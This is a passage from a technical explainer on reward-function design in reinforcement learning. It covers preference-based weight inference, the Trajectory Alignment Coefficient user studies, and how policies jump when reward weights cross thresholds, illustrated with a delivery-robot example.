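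Suppose an expert ranks the robot's routes B, C, A, as the true reward does.

| c | Order under the reward | P | Q | Coefficient | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, C | 1 | 2 | −0.33 | A | 6 |
| 40 | B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | B | 0 |
| 50 | B, C, A | 3 | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 150 | C, B, A | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | C | 4 |

When c is about 43, A and C tie under the reward, so P is 2, Q is 0, X₀ is 1 and the coefficient is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

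Setting c to 40 or 150 gives the same coefficient, but only 40 leads to the best route, because the robot takes only the top-ranked route. The coefficient also doesn't identify a single best weight, since any c between about 43 and 100 scores 1. Its main advantages are that it can be computed without a trained policy or a known true reward, and that it stays the same when the weights are rescaled or potential terms are added to an endless task.

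In their first study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They report that seeing the coefficient raised the rate of choosing rewards that trained good policies by 41%, compared with seeing the reward functions alone. Choosing between finished rewards is much easier than writing one, so the researchers then ran a harder test.

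### Eight weights for a moon lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set the weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a vehicle must land on a pad between two flags. Four of the eight reward features measure how the vehicle's distance from the pad, speed, tilt and number of legs on the ground change from one step to the next. The other four record side engine use, main engine use, a crash and a safe landing.

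One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of the pairs and then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After each change, all 11 participants saw the total reward for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers trained agents only on the final weights, so the study tests an alternative to the usual procedure of watching trained agents and doesn't measure how well that procedure would have done.

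Agents were trained on each participant's reward from five random starts and tested on 125 landings. The group that saw the coefficient averaged 44 adjustments, and its agents landed on the pad in an average of 63% of runs, compared with 50 adjustments and 20% of runs for the group that didn't. The group that saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload.

| Saw the coefficient? | Coefficient of final weights | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
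|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 99.2% | 89 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 16.8% | 55 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.64 | 99.2% | 86 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

The 20% comes entirely from one participant. Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test that compares the ranks of the success rates. We can check this by counting. The 11 success rates can be divided into groups of six and five in 462 ways, and 21 of them favour the group of six at least as strongly as the real division did, which gives a p-value of 0.045. Including equally large differences in the other direction doubles the p-value to 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more person in the group without the coefficient had reached 99.2%, even the one-sided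 p-value would have been 0.12.

The evidence that the coefficient helps is weak, although the effect is plausible. Both groups could see which pairs their weights put in the wrong order, but the coefficient saved people who had it from counting those pairs after every change.

The three participants with the lowest coefficients all had a success rate of 0%, and each gave an important feature the wrong sign. Two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and one rewarded it for crashing. The distance feature goes up as the lander moves away, so its weight has to be negative, which is easy to get backwards.

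The coefficient was less useful for telling apart rewards without such obvious mistakes. Two participants, one from each group, chose the same weights for distance (−1), leg contact (1), crashing (−10) and safe landing (10). One participant weighted tilt at −1 and subtracted 0.1 for each step of engine use, while the other weighted tilt at −0.1 and had no engine penalty. The only other difference was a small one on speed. The reward with the engine penalty never produced a landing on the pad, while the other produced one every time. The engine penalty is a likely cause because it accumulates, and 100 steps with one engine firing cancel out the reward for a safe landing. Yet the reward that failed had the higher coefficient, 0.68 against 0.62.

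Another participant gave a safe landing a weight of 1,000 and every other feature a weight of zero, and the agents reached the pad in 16.8% of runs. Safe landings may have been too rare early in training for the agents to learn from them. Or the agents may have been landing safely beside the pad, since distance, the only feature that refers to the pad, had no weight. Better exploration or a potential term would address the first problem, and the second would require a different reward, but the success rate doesn't show which problem the agents had.

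Muslimani and colleagues also had an optimiser fit the weights to all 148 comparisons instead of tuning them by hand. Ten fits using a smooth version of the coefficient averaged a 70% success rate, close to that of the participants who saw the coefficient. A more common fitting method averaged 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 20 sets of fitted weights had coefficients of at least 0.80. The simulation's default weights have a coefficient of 0.62, yet agents trained on them landed on the pad every time.

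This is probably partly because the expert also judged pairs in which both landers failed, and preferred a quick crash to one after a long hover because it used less fuel. A reward can rank crashes differently from the expert and still train an agent that doesn't crash.

The researchers repeated the comparison in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where they fitted only the weight on progress along the track. The smooth coefficient gave a weight of about 7, and the more common method gave about 0.5. The resulting rewards had almost the same coefficient, 0.97 and 0.965, but the agents' best laps averaged 270.7 seconds with the larger weight and 277.7 seconds with the smaller.

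## Can the weights be inferred from people's answers?

A designer who can't say how many minutes a near-miss is worth may still know which of two trips they prefer. Suppose they prefer the delivery robot's route B to route A. Route B takes four minutes longer but avoids 0.2 near-misses, so c, the penalty in minutes for one near-miss, must be above 20. If they also prefer B to C, which takes eight minutes longer than B and avoids another 0.08 near-misses, then c must be below 100.

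The same reasoning works for any number of features. If x(τ) is the list of feature totals for a trajectory τ, then preferring τ₁ to τ₂ means

$$w\cdot\big(x(\tau_1)-x(\tau_2)\big)\ge 0.$$

The weights that satisfy this condition lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each new answer adds a boundary, and the weights that agree with every answer form a cone. With two features, the cone is a range of ratios, here c between 20 and 100. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses comparisons like these to check weights someone has already chosen, but the same comparisons can also determine the weights.

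If the designer preferred C to A, the lower limit would rise to about 43. Comparing the three routes could not narrow the range further, so any later questions would have to be about other trips, which can be hypothetical. For example, asking whether the designer would accept six extra minutes to avoid 0.1 near-misses tests whether c is above 60. If each question halves the range, seven correct answers narrow it from 20–100 to less than one minute wide. The extra precision is useful only if the robot will work elsewhere, because any c between 20 and 100 selects B on this map.

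### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes give the wrong answer, and with strict half-spaces a single mistake can rule out the correct weights for good. Most methods therefore treat an answer as evidence instead of proof. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one trajectory depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\,[R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)]\big)}.$$

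A person choosing between two equally good trips picks each one half the time, and picks the better one more often as the gap between them grows. The number β sets how sharply the choice depends on that gap. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability of the person's answer under those weights, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the designer starts with three equally likely values of c, and β is 0.5 per minute.

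| c | Before any answers | After preferring B to A | After also preferring B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 12% | 21% |
| 50 | 33% | 43% | 69% |
| 150 | 33% | 45% | 10% |

The half-space method would have eliminated 10 and 150, but here they only become less likely. If one of the first two answers was a mistake, later answers could still make 10 or 150 likely again.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes how the same rule combines several kinds of feedback. A person might guide a robot arm through a whole task, push it aside when it goes wrong, and rank some of its attempts. If these kinds of feedback are independent once the weights are fixed, their probabilities multiply. The calculation also assumes that the robot already has the right features. Mehta and Losey consider that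 unrealistic for new tasks, so they train a neural network as the reward instead.

### Choosing the next question

Some questions narrow the range much faster than others. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose each pair of trajectories to remove as much of the remaining volume of plausible weights as possible. If c could be anywhere between 20 and 100, a question that tests whether it is above 60 removes half the range whatever the answer, while one that tests whether it is above 90 will probably remove only an eighth.

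The question that best divides the range can also be hard to answer. If c is really 50, spending six minutes to avoid 0.1 near-misses is a bad deal by only one minute, and with β at 0.5 the designer would answer correctly only 62% of the time. Spending an hour to avoid one whole near-miss tests the same boundary, and under the model the designer would answer correctly 99% of the time. That prediction depends on bigger differences being easier to judge, and real people may find the trade just as difficult at ten times the size.

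Informative questions can show people strange behaviour. Katz and colleagues show a pair of clips chosen to maximise the expected information from the answer. This criterion came after volume removal and outperformed it. In one clip a car repeatedly crashes into another, and in the other the car leaves the road and starts driving backwards. To get more realistic pairs, they picked two sets of weights that were both plausible but far apart, computed the best trajectory for each, and showed people those trajectories. For the robot, this would mean comparing the best route at c = 30 with the best route at c = 90, on a map where they differ.

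Each participant answered 100 such questions about driving, then 75 standard ones used for testing. That is a lot for four handwritten features, but the researchers also needed the answers to train the extra learned feature. In the earlier study by Sadigh and colleagues, the fitted rewards were similar across participants. Katz and colleagues suspect that the features were too coarse to capture personal driving styles, but the participants may simply have had similar preferences.

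### From a task description to weights

Shi and Knox, in a paper from August 2026, propose a complete procedure for people with no experience of designing rewards. The designer starts with a list of objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be ways to "minimise time", which is given the outcome variable of trip duration in seconds. Some of the suggested measures are questionable. For collisions, the example is peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), which would also penalise a hard stop that prevents a collision.

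The second step removes redundant variables, to avoid counting one concern twice. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which, and can leave out a variable if the reward already includes all its direct causes. Shi and Knox show that a standard network-flow algorithm finds the least burdensome acceptable set. But a weighted sum of causes doesn't always capture their effect. If the robot's speed and the crowding on its route together cause near-misses, the designer can drop near-misses and keep the other two. But speed probably matters most in a crowd, and a sum of separate penalties for speed and crowding can't represent that.

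The third step fits the weights with a cutting-plane method. In each round, the algorithm computes a centre of the region of weights that are still possible. It then constructs two trajectories for the person to compare, chosen so that the boundary between weights that favour one and weights that favour the other passes near that centre. Either answer therefore removes a substantial part of the region. The method needs O(n log κ) questions, where n is the number of features, κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the acceptable error. Ignoring the slow growth of the logarithm, twice as many features need about twice as many questions. Halving the acceptable error adds a number of questions proportional to n. The formula omits a constant factor, so it doesn't give an actual count.

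A designer who invents the trajectories needs no recordings and can ask about any trade-off. But the person answering then compares lists of numbers, such as 14 minutes and 0.10 near-misses against 20 minutes and 0.05. A video of the trip might show that the route runs under the windows of a hospital ward, which nobody could tell from those numbers.

Shi and Knox emphasise that the answers can never conflict. Each question divides the weights that are still possible, so some remain whichever answer the person gives. This is true even when an answer is wrong. Suppose c is really 50, the starting range is 0 to 200, and the designer misreads the first question and indicates that c is above 100. Every later answer is correct and puts c below the value tested. The range shrinks to 100–150, then 100–125, and closes in on 100, where B and C tie, without any contradiction to reveal the error. A method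 that asked overlapping questions would collect conflicting answers, which are inconvenient but would show that a mistake had been made.

The procedure therefore relies on consistently correct answers. Shi and Knox's paper reports no experiments, either with people or with simulated answers, and the bound on the number of questions comes from optimisation theory.

### Asking about the features themselves

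A choice between two trips doesn't show the reason for it. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added questions about features to the usual comparisons. Suppose the robot's designer also cares about noise, and chooses the slower of two routes because it is safer and quieter. The choice shows only that safety and quiet together outweigh the lost time. If the designer adds that safety was the deciding factor, we can reasonably infer that the safety gain counted for more than the noise reduction, which gives a second boundary on the weights from the same comparison.

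In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested two additions to ordinary comparisons. In one, people also say which option is better on each feature, such as which of two mushrooms has the better colour. These answers show which direction a person prefers on a feature, but give little information about how much the feature matters to them. They would not help in choosing c, since everyone prefers fewer minutes and fewer near-misses. They might have helped the moon-lander participants who gave a feature the wrong sign.

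The other addition uses the features people leave out when they describe what mattered to their choice. The method treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that choice, so it swaps the values of those features between the two options and assumes the preference would stay the same. If a person mentions only one of six features, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

Suppose the designer prefers a trip of 12 minutes and 0.10 near-misses to one of 16 minutes and 0.20, and says only that it's safer. The choice gives no information about c, because the first trip is better on both counts. The method then swaps the minutes and infers that the designer would also prefer 16 minutes with 0.10 near-misses to 12 minutes with 0.20, which implies that c is above 40. That is correct if the designer's c is 50. But a designer with a c of 30 could easily have given the same explanation,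 thinking the time saving too obvious to mention, and the method would wrongly conclude that their c is above 40.

In the mushroom task, each mushroom had six features, each with three possible values, and one, three or all six features affected the reward. With simulated answers, using both additions together required the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and it helped most when only one feature mattered. Peng and colleagues found a similar advantage over plain comparisons in a flight-booking task with eight features and 20 reward functions. For that task, people wrote the descriptions and GPT-4 turned them into lists of relevant features.

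They then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The combined method again learned the most accurate rewards. But the researchers gave participants reward functions to use instead of their own preferences, and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore tested whether people can apply and report weights they already know, while a designer looking for weights doesn't know them yet.

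The evidence on effort is also limited. People who answered the feature questions without describing their reasons took significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms, while people who answered the questions and described their reasons did not. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features is more natural than judging all of them. But by their account, the people who wrote descriptions also had to do everything required of those who only answered the feature questions, so chance differences between groups of 12 may explain the result.

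### Teaching the features before the weights

All these methods need features first. Bobu and colleagues developed a way for people to teach a robot arm new ones. To teach "closeness to the laptop", a person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable. The recording is called a feature trace, and the method assumes that the feature decreases along it, so the person doesn't have to score any position. A trace of 31 positions, the average in their experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs, and a neural network learns the feature from those pairs using the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Bobu and colleagues then normalise the features and fit the weights from demonstrations or corrections.

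The arm can also detect when its reward may be missing a feature. When someone pushes the arm, the software calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features already in the reward. If the real push was much larger, the person was probably trying to change something else, and the system prompts them for traces.

An expert needed only about four traces to teach a simple feature such as height above a table. In the main test, the arm had two features and lacked a third. Learning the missing feature first gave a more accurate reward than training a neural network directly on demonstrations, at every amount of data tested.

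Twelve people new to the method, most with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than features an expert taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096). When the arm lacked only one feature, rewards that used a novice-taught feature still beat the network trained on demonstrations, even though an expert had recorded those demonstrations on the real arm. When novices taught all the features, the advantage was no longer reliable. The researchers blame both the noise and the awkward interface, which seems fair, since participants complained about the mouse. The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people notice that a feature is missing.

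### Weights that the answers cannot separate

Even perfect answers may be consistent with several sets of weights. For example, if the score for pedestrian discomfort equals the near-miss count on every route, the answers determine only the sum of the two weights. Penalties of 50 and 0, 25 and 25, or 0 and 50 all predict the same choices, however many routes the designer compares.

This does no harm as long as near-misses and discomfort occur together. In a new building, though, the robot might often startle people at a blind corner in a corridor without coming close to them. It would use that corridor freely if the whole penalty were on near-misses, but avoid it if the whole penalty were on discomfort. Invented comparisons that add discomfort without adding near-misses could separate the two weights in advance, if the designer can picture such a case. Bobu and colleagues had a related problem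 when they taught features, because the arm's positions and orientations were so correlated in their data that they trained on one or the other.

Inferring a reward from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, adds another ambiguity. Suppose one in ten of a robot's trips across a lobby ends in a near-miss. A penalty of 50 for each near-miss and a penalty of 5 for each crossing both average 5 per crossing, so they lead to the same behaviour. In a building where one crossing in a hundred ends in a near-miss, the averages become 0.5 and 5, and the robot may choose different routes depending on which penalty it learned.

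Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average fixed. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when some combination of redistribution, potential shaping and positive rescaling turns one into the other. Watching someone's behaviour in one building can't distinguish such rewards, but asking them to compare single trips can. For example, a designer who prefers a crossing without a near-miss to one with a near-miss is penalising the near-miss itself, not just the crossing.

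### When the model of the person is wrong

Every method for inferring weights assumes something about how people choose. Some errors in that assumption are harmless. For example, if the designer's answers are less reliable than the software assumes, so that β is too high, the fitted weights all shrink by roughly the same factor and c stays about the same.

An error that affects one feature more than another changes the estimate of c. Suppose the designer's true c is 50, but they imagine near-misses happening twice as often as they do. Their answers will match those of someone with accurate beliefs and a c of 100. The answers will be perfectly consistent with one another, and asking more questions will only bring the estimate closer to 100.

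*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person in a grid with two rewards. The person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the nearer reward, and walks to it. A learner that assumes nearly optimal behaviour concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other. In simulations with randomly generated problems and with a car, irrationality harmed inference far more when the learner wrongly assumed nearly optimal choices than when it knew the type of irrationality.

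The assumption will never be exactly right, so the size of the resulting error matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a worst-case result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In any problem with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible value. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues argue that such a contrived case is unlikely in practice.

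For the hopeful case they add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it rules out people who turn away from an option as its reward increases. If θ is the true list of reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^2\le\frac{2}{m}\,D.$$

Here D measures how far the model's choice probabilities differ from the person's. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant m comes from the condition. The bound applies to the squared error, so D must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error in the parameters.

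Hong and colleagues found that a more accurate model of the person gave a more accurate reward, both for simulated people and for ten real ones. They ran the tests in small grids and a version of Lunar Lander. The simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning, and the real people often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. But each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad, so none tested whether a wrong model distorts the trade-off between several features. And in the test with real people, the researchers improved the model by steadily mixing in more of the observed behaviour, while actual research on human biases may not approach the truth so directly.

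Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They derive exact conditions under which the inferred reward stays within a chosen distance of the true one, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2024, covers both this problem and the ambiguity of rewards.

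Skalse and Abate object partly to Hong and colleagues' use of the ordinary distance between parameters, which can be misleading. The robot's weights of −1 and −50 are about 50 units from −2 and −100, although both pairs rank every policy the same way. Weights of −0.001 and −0.05 are only 0.1 units from +0.001 and +0.05, which rank the policies in reverse order. Skalse and Abate instead remove the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescale both rewards to the same length and then compare them. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and don't establish when log-concavity holds.

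The pessimistic result seems the safer guide to what anyone can guarantee, but the experiments suggest that ordinary biases often do less damage than the worst case. Both papers study demonstrations. Comparisons avoid some of the errors that can arise there, such as a mistake about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. If the designer sends the robot along C because B is closed that day, software that treats B as open will infer that c is above 100. When the designer compares two trips on a screen, the software has both options as input.

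Learning the biases from the same answers as the weights does not work in general. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) as showing that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both the reward and the person's way of choosing from one set of data. For example, the designer who imagines twice as many near-misses would give the same answers with a c of 50 as an unbiased designer with a c of 100. Asking the designer to estimate the number of near-misses on a route where the true number is known could distinguish the two cases.

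## How far does the policy move when a weight is slightly wrong?

If the delivery robot's designer lowers c, the penalty in minutes for one near-miss, from 50 to 21, the robot keeps taking route B. If the designer lowers it to 19, the robot switches to route A and has three times as many near-misses. The size of an error in a weight therefore matters less than whether the error crosses a switching threshold.

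### Regions and switching thresholds

Each route's total cost is a straight line in c: 10 + 0.30c for A, 14 + 0.10c for B and 22 + 0.02c for C. The thresholds are the values of c where the lowest line changes, 20 and 100, which match the limits from the designer's comparisons between routes. A and C also tie at about c = 43, but B's total cost is lower there, so the best route doesn't change.

| c | Best route | Its cost | Its near-misses |
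|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | A | 15.7 | 0.30 |
| 21 | B | 16.1 | 0.10 |
| 50 | B | 19.0 | 0.10 |
| 99 | B | 23.9 | 0.10 |
| 101 | C | 24.0 | 0.02 |

The same picture holds for any number of features. A policy with feature expectations μ(π) has the value w·μ(π), which is linear in the weights, and the best available value is the highest of these linear functions:

$$V^*(w)=\max_\pi\; w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

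*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the resulting surface as piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it is made of flat pieces that meet at creases and it bends only upwards. On each piece one policy is best, and the slope is that policy's list of feature expectations. The robot's value is the negative of its cost, so as c rises, the value falls by 0.30 per unit of c on A, then by 0.10 on B and 0.02 on C.

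The weights for which a given policy is best form a convex cone, because comparing it with each other policy rules out a half-space of weights, just as each of a person's answers did when the weights were inferred from comparisons. So if B is best at c = 30 and at c = 90, it is also best at every c in between.

Convexity also determines the direction in which behaviour changes. Suppose π is best under w and π′ is best under w′. Then w·(μ − μ′) and w′·(μ′ − μ) are both at least zero, and adding them gives

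$$(w'-w)\cdot(\mu'-\mu)\ge 0.$$

If only one weight changes, the expected total of that feature under the best policy moves in the same direction as the weight or stays the same. For example, a higher penalty on near-misses may not reduce their expected number, but it can't increase it.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, study problems with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and some chance of starting in every state. In these problems, the achievable feature expectations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. They prove that two corners joined by an edge almost always correspond to policies that differ in a single state, so crossing a threshold typically changes the policy in only one state. Exceptions require exact coincidences in the environment,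 which have probability zero when rewards and transition probabilities are chosen at random.

Crossing one threshold therefore usually changes one action in one state. That can still change the whole trip if the action is the turn at the depot that commits the robot to a route. But when a task involves many separate decisions, each threshold affects only a little of the behaviour. Suppose the robot serves 100 customers, and the value of c at which it switches to a safer route is 1 for the first customer, 2 for the second and so on. Lowering c by 2 changes the route for about two customers, so the average number of near-misses changes almost smoothly with c.

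The theorem also makes the thresholds easier to compute. With 8 states and 7 actions there are about 5.8 million policies that never randomise, but each has only 48 neighbours that differ from it in one state. Li and colleagues' algorithm solves the problem once for an arbitrary set of positive weights, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has found every policy that is best for some positive weights. They tested it on problems of about this size and assumed that the environment's dynamics are fully known, which is rarely true for a robot in a real building.

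### How much reward a wrong weight can cost

Let w\* be the true weights and ŵ the weights used in training. Let μ\* be the feature expectations of the best policy under w\*, and μ̂ those of the best policy under ŵ, which is the policy the agent learns if training succeeds. The regret is w\*·(μ\* − μ̂). The learned policy is the best one under ŵ, so ŵ·(μ\* − μ̂) cannot be positive, and subtracting it cannot make the expression smaller:

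$$\text{regret}=w^*\cdot(\mu^*-\hat\mu)\;\le\;w^*\cdot(\mu^*-\hat\mu)-\hat w\cdot(\mu^*-\hat\mu)=(w^*-\hat w)\cdot(\mu^*-\hat\mu).$$

Suppose the true c is 50 and the designer uses 19. The weight is off by 31, and routes A and B differ by 0.20 near-misses, so the bound on regret is 31 × 0.20 = 6.2. The actual regret is 6. The difference of 0.2 is the margin by which A beats B when c is 19. In general, the bound exceeds the regret by exactly the learned policy's margin under the wrong weights.

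| True c | c used in training | Route taken | Bound | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 19 | A | 6.2 | 6 |
| 50 | 1 | A | 9.8 | 6 |
| 50 | 150 | C | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 1,000 | C | 76 | 4 |
| 20.5 | 19.5 | A | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bound is close to the actual regret just past a threshold but much too high far beyond it, because the regret stops growing once the robot has switched. The bound also requires both sets of weights to have the same scale, so both should give minutes a weight of −1.

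An error in a weight contributes to the bound in proportion to how far the two policies differ on that feature. If every sensible policy uses about the same amount of battery, even a badly wrong weight on battery use does little harm. A designer can therefore estimate the possible loss before training. Near-misses vary by at most 0.28 across the three routes, so an error of 10 in c can make the result worse by at most 2.8 minutes per trip. The effects of errors in several weights add up, or partly cancel if they have opposite signs. The bound also covers a missing feature, which is treated as a weight wrongly set to zero, but a designer who has overlooked the feature doesn't know how far the policies differ on it.

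In the last row of the table, near-misses triple, but the regret is only a tenth of a minute per trip. Over 10,000 trips, the robot on route A saves 40,000 minutes and has 2,000 extra near-misses, which are equivalent to 41,000 minutes at the designer's true rate of 20.5 minutes per near-miss. The regret is small because these two large effects almost cancel at that rate. However, the time savings go to customers while the near-misses happen to pedestrians, who may reasonably consider the change large.

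The designer should also be cautious about a small regret because it is calculated with uncertain weights. If the true c were 30 instead of 20.5, the same switch to A would have a regret of 2 minutes per trip, or 20,000 minutes in total.

### Values change gradually and policies jump

The value of the best policy changes continuously with the weights, because it is a maximum of linear functions. Kusari and How (2019), in *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, used this to estimate values for weights they had not trained on. In one test, an agent on a small grid could end in a good state worth +1 or a bad one worth −1, and received a small penalty for every step before that. They computed the optimal values for per-step rewards from 0 to −0.5, at intervals of 0.1, and fitted a smooth statistical model to them. At −0.23, the model's predictions were typically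 off by about 0.004. At −0.60, outside the range they had covered, the typical error was about 0.22.

Kusari and How also infer that policies can be interpolated smoothly, which doesn't follow. The robot's lowest cost is 15.7 when c is 19 and 16.1 when c is 21. The average, 15.9, is a good estimate of the true cost when c is 20, which is 16. But the robot takes route A at one of those two values of c and route B at the other, and no route lies halfway between them. The paper's proof limits how fast the value can change with the weights, which rules out jumps in the value but not abrupt changes in its slope where one policy replaces another.

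Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, makes this contrast precise. The first result concerns the optimal value of an action, meaning the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

To see why, let D be the largest change in any optimal value. An action's value can change by at most ε through its immediate reward and by at most γD through everything that follows, so D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). This means the optimal values are Lipschitz continuous in the rewards.

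The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so a small change in the reward at each step can have a large effect over a long task. When γ is 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step can lower a value by as much as 10, which was the reward for a safe landing in one participant's reward function in the moon-lander study. The result applies to weights if ε is set by multiplying each weight's error by the largest size of its feature and adding up the products, because the error in the reward at any step can't exceed that sum.

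Xu then shows that the policy also changes continuously wherever the best action is unique in every state and remains so for all nearby rewards. With finitely many states and actions, the policy therefore doesn't change at all until another action's value equals the best one's. If the best action's value is at least g higher than any other's in every state, a reward change smaller than g(1 − γ)/2 doesn't change the policy, because the best action's value can fall and another's can rise by less than g/2 each. The choice of route at the depot is a single decision, so γ can be set to 0. At a c of 50, B's cost is 4 minutes lower than C's, so the robot stays on B as long as every route's cost changes by less than 2 minutes. At a c of 21, B's cost is only 0.2 minutes lower than A's, and the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.1 minutes.

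When two actions tie, the margin is zero, and an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best action. Xu proves this by taking two equally good actions in some state, adding a tiny amount to the value of one, and working backwards to find a reward that produces the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most 1 + γ times the amount added. Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent the policy from changing abruptly. A robot that tosses a coin between A and B when c is exactly 20 would take B every time if c were 20.001.

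Ties between policies with different feature expectations are rare because they occur only on the boundaries between regions, and a randomly chosen set of weights has zero probability of falling exactly on one. But policies with the same feature expectations tie under every set of weights. For example, travelling along B at a steady speed ties with racing along it and then idling in the doorway. Changing c cannot break this tie, but adding a tiny bonus for smooth driving would.

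Xu argues that ties of this kind are common in language models. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise gives the same score to a brief solution, a rambling one, and one that happens to reach the right answer through nonsensical reasoning. A small extra reward for brevity or a particular format could then change the style of every answer at once. This seems a more realistic concern than a weight that happens to be at a threshold.

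### Smoothing the jump with randomness

One remedy is to reward the agent for varying its choices. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and entropy regularisation adds the entropy, multiplied by a temperature α, to the reward at every step. The best policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value including later entropy bonuses, so actions with nearly equal values get nearly equal probabilities.

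For this policy, Xu proves a limit on how far the choices can move when the reward changes:

$$d_{TV}(\pi_1,\pi_2)\le\frac{\lVert\Delta R\rVert}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here ‖ΔR‖ is the largest change in any reward. The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one policy into the other.

At a temperature of 1, lowering c from 21 to 19 moves the probability of B from about 0.55 to 0.45, instead of from 1 to 0. Route A's weighted total changes the most, by 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 minutes, so the bound is 0.3 when γ is 0. The actual distance is about 0.1.

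| Temperature | Share of trips on B at c = 21 | Share of trips on B at c = 19 | Average loss at c = 50, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 45% | 43% | 2.1 |

The last column shows the drawback of this stability. At a temperature of 5, the robot's choices hardly change when c crosses the threshold at 20, but even with the correct c of 50 it takes B on only 57% of trips. The losses are measured in the original reward, without the entropy bonus. Xu accepts this trade-off and adds that a language model that spreads its choices more widely may also produce more flawed or invented content if the reward barely penalises such content.

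The bound is weak for long tasks. With a temperature of 1 and a γ of 0.99, a reward change of 0.02 per step raises the bound to 1, the largest possible distance.

Language models are usually trained with a related penalty for departing from a reference policy, often the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Xu describes it as a tie-breaker that favours whichever good policy is closest to the reference. The smoothness bound also holds with this penalty, with β in place of α, because subtracting the penalty is the same as adding an entropy bonus and a fixed reward of β log π_ref for each action, where π_ref is the reference policy's probability of taking that action. Changing the weights does not change this fixed reward, so it cancels out of ΔR.

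How much this helps depends on β, which started at 0.001 in Xu's experiments. At that value, a reward change of 0.002 is enough to make the bound useless, even for a single decision. The penalty may still restrain training in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will smooth out a jump.

### Evidence from trained language models

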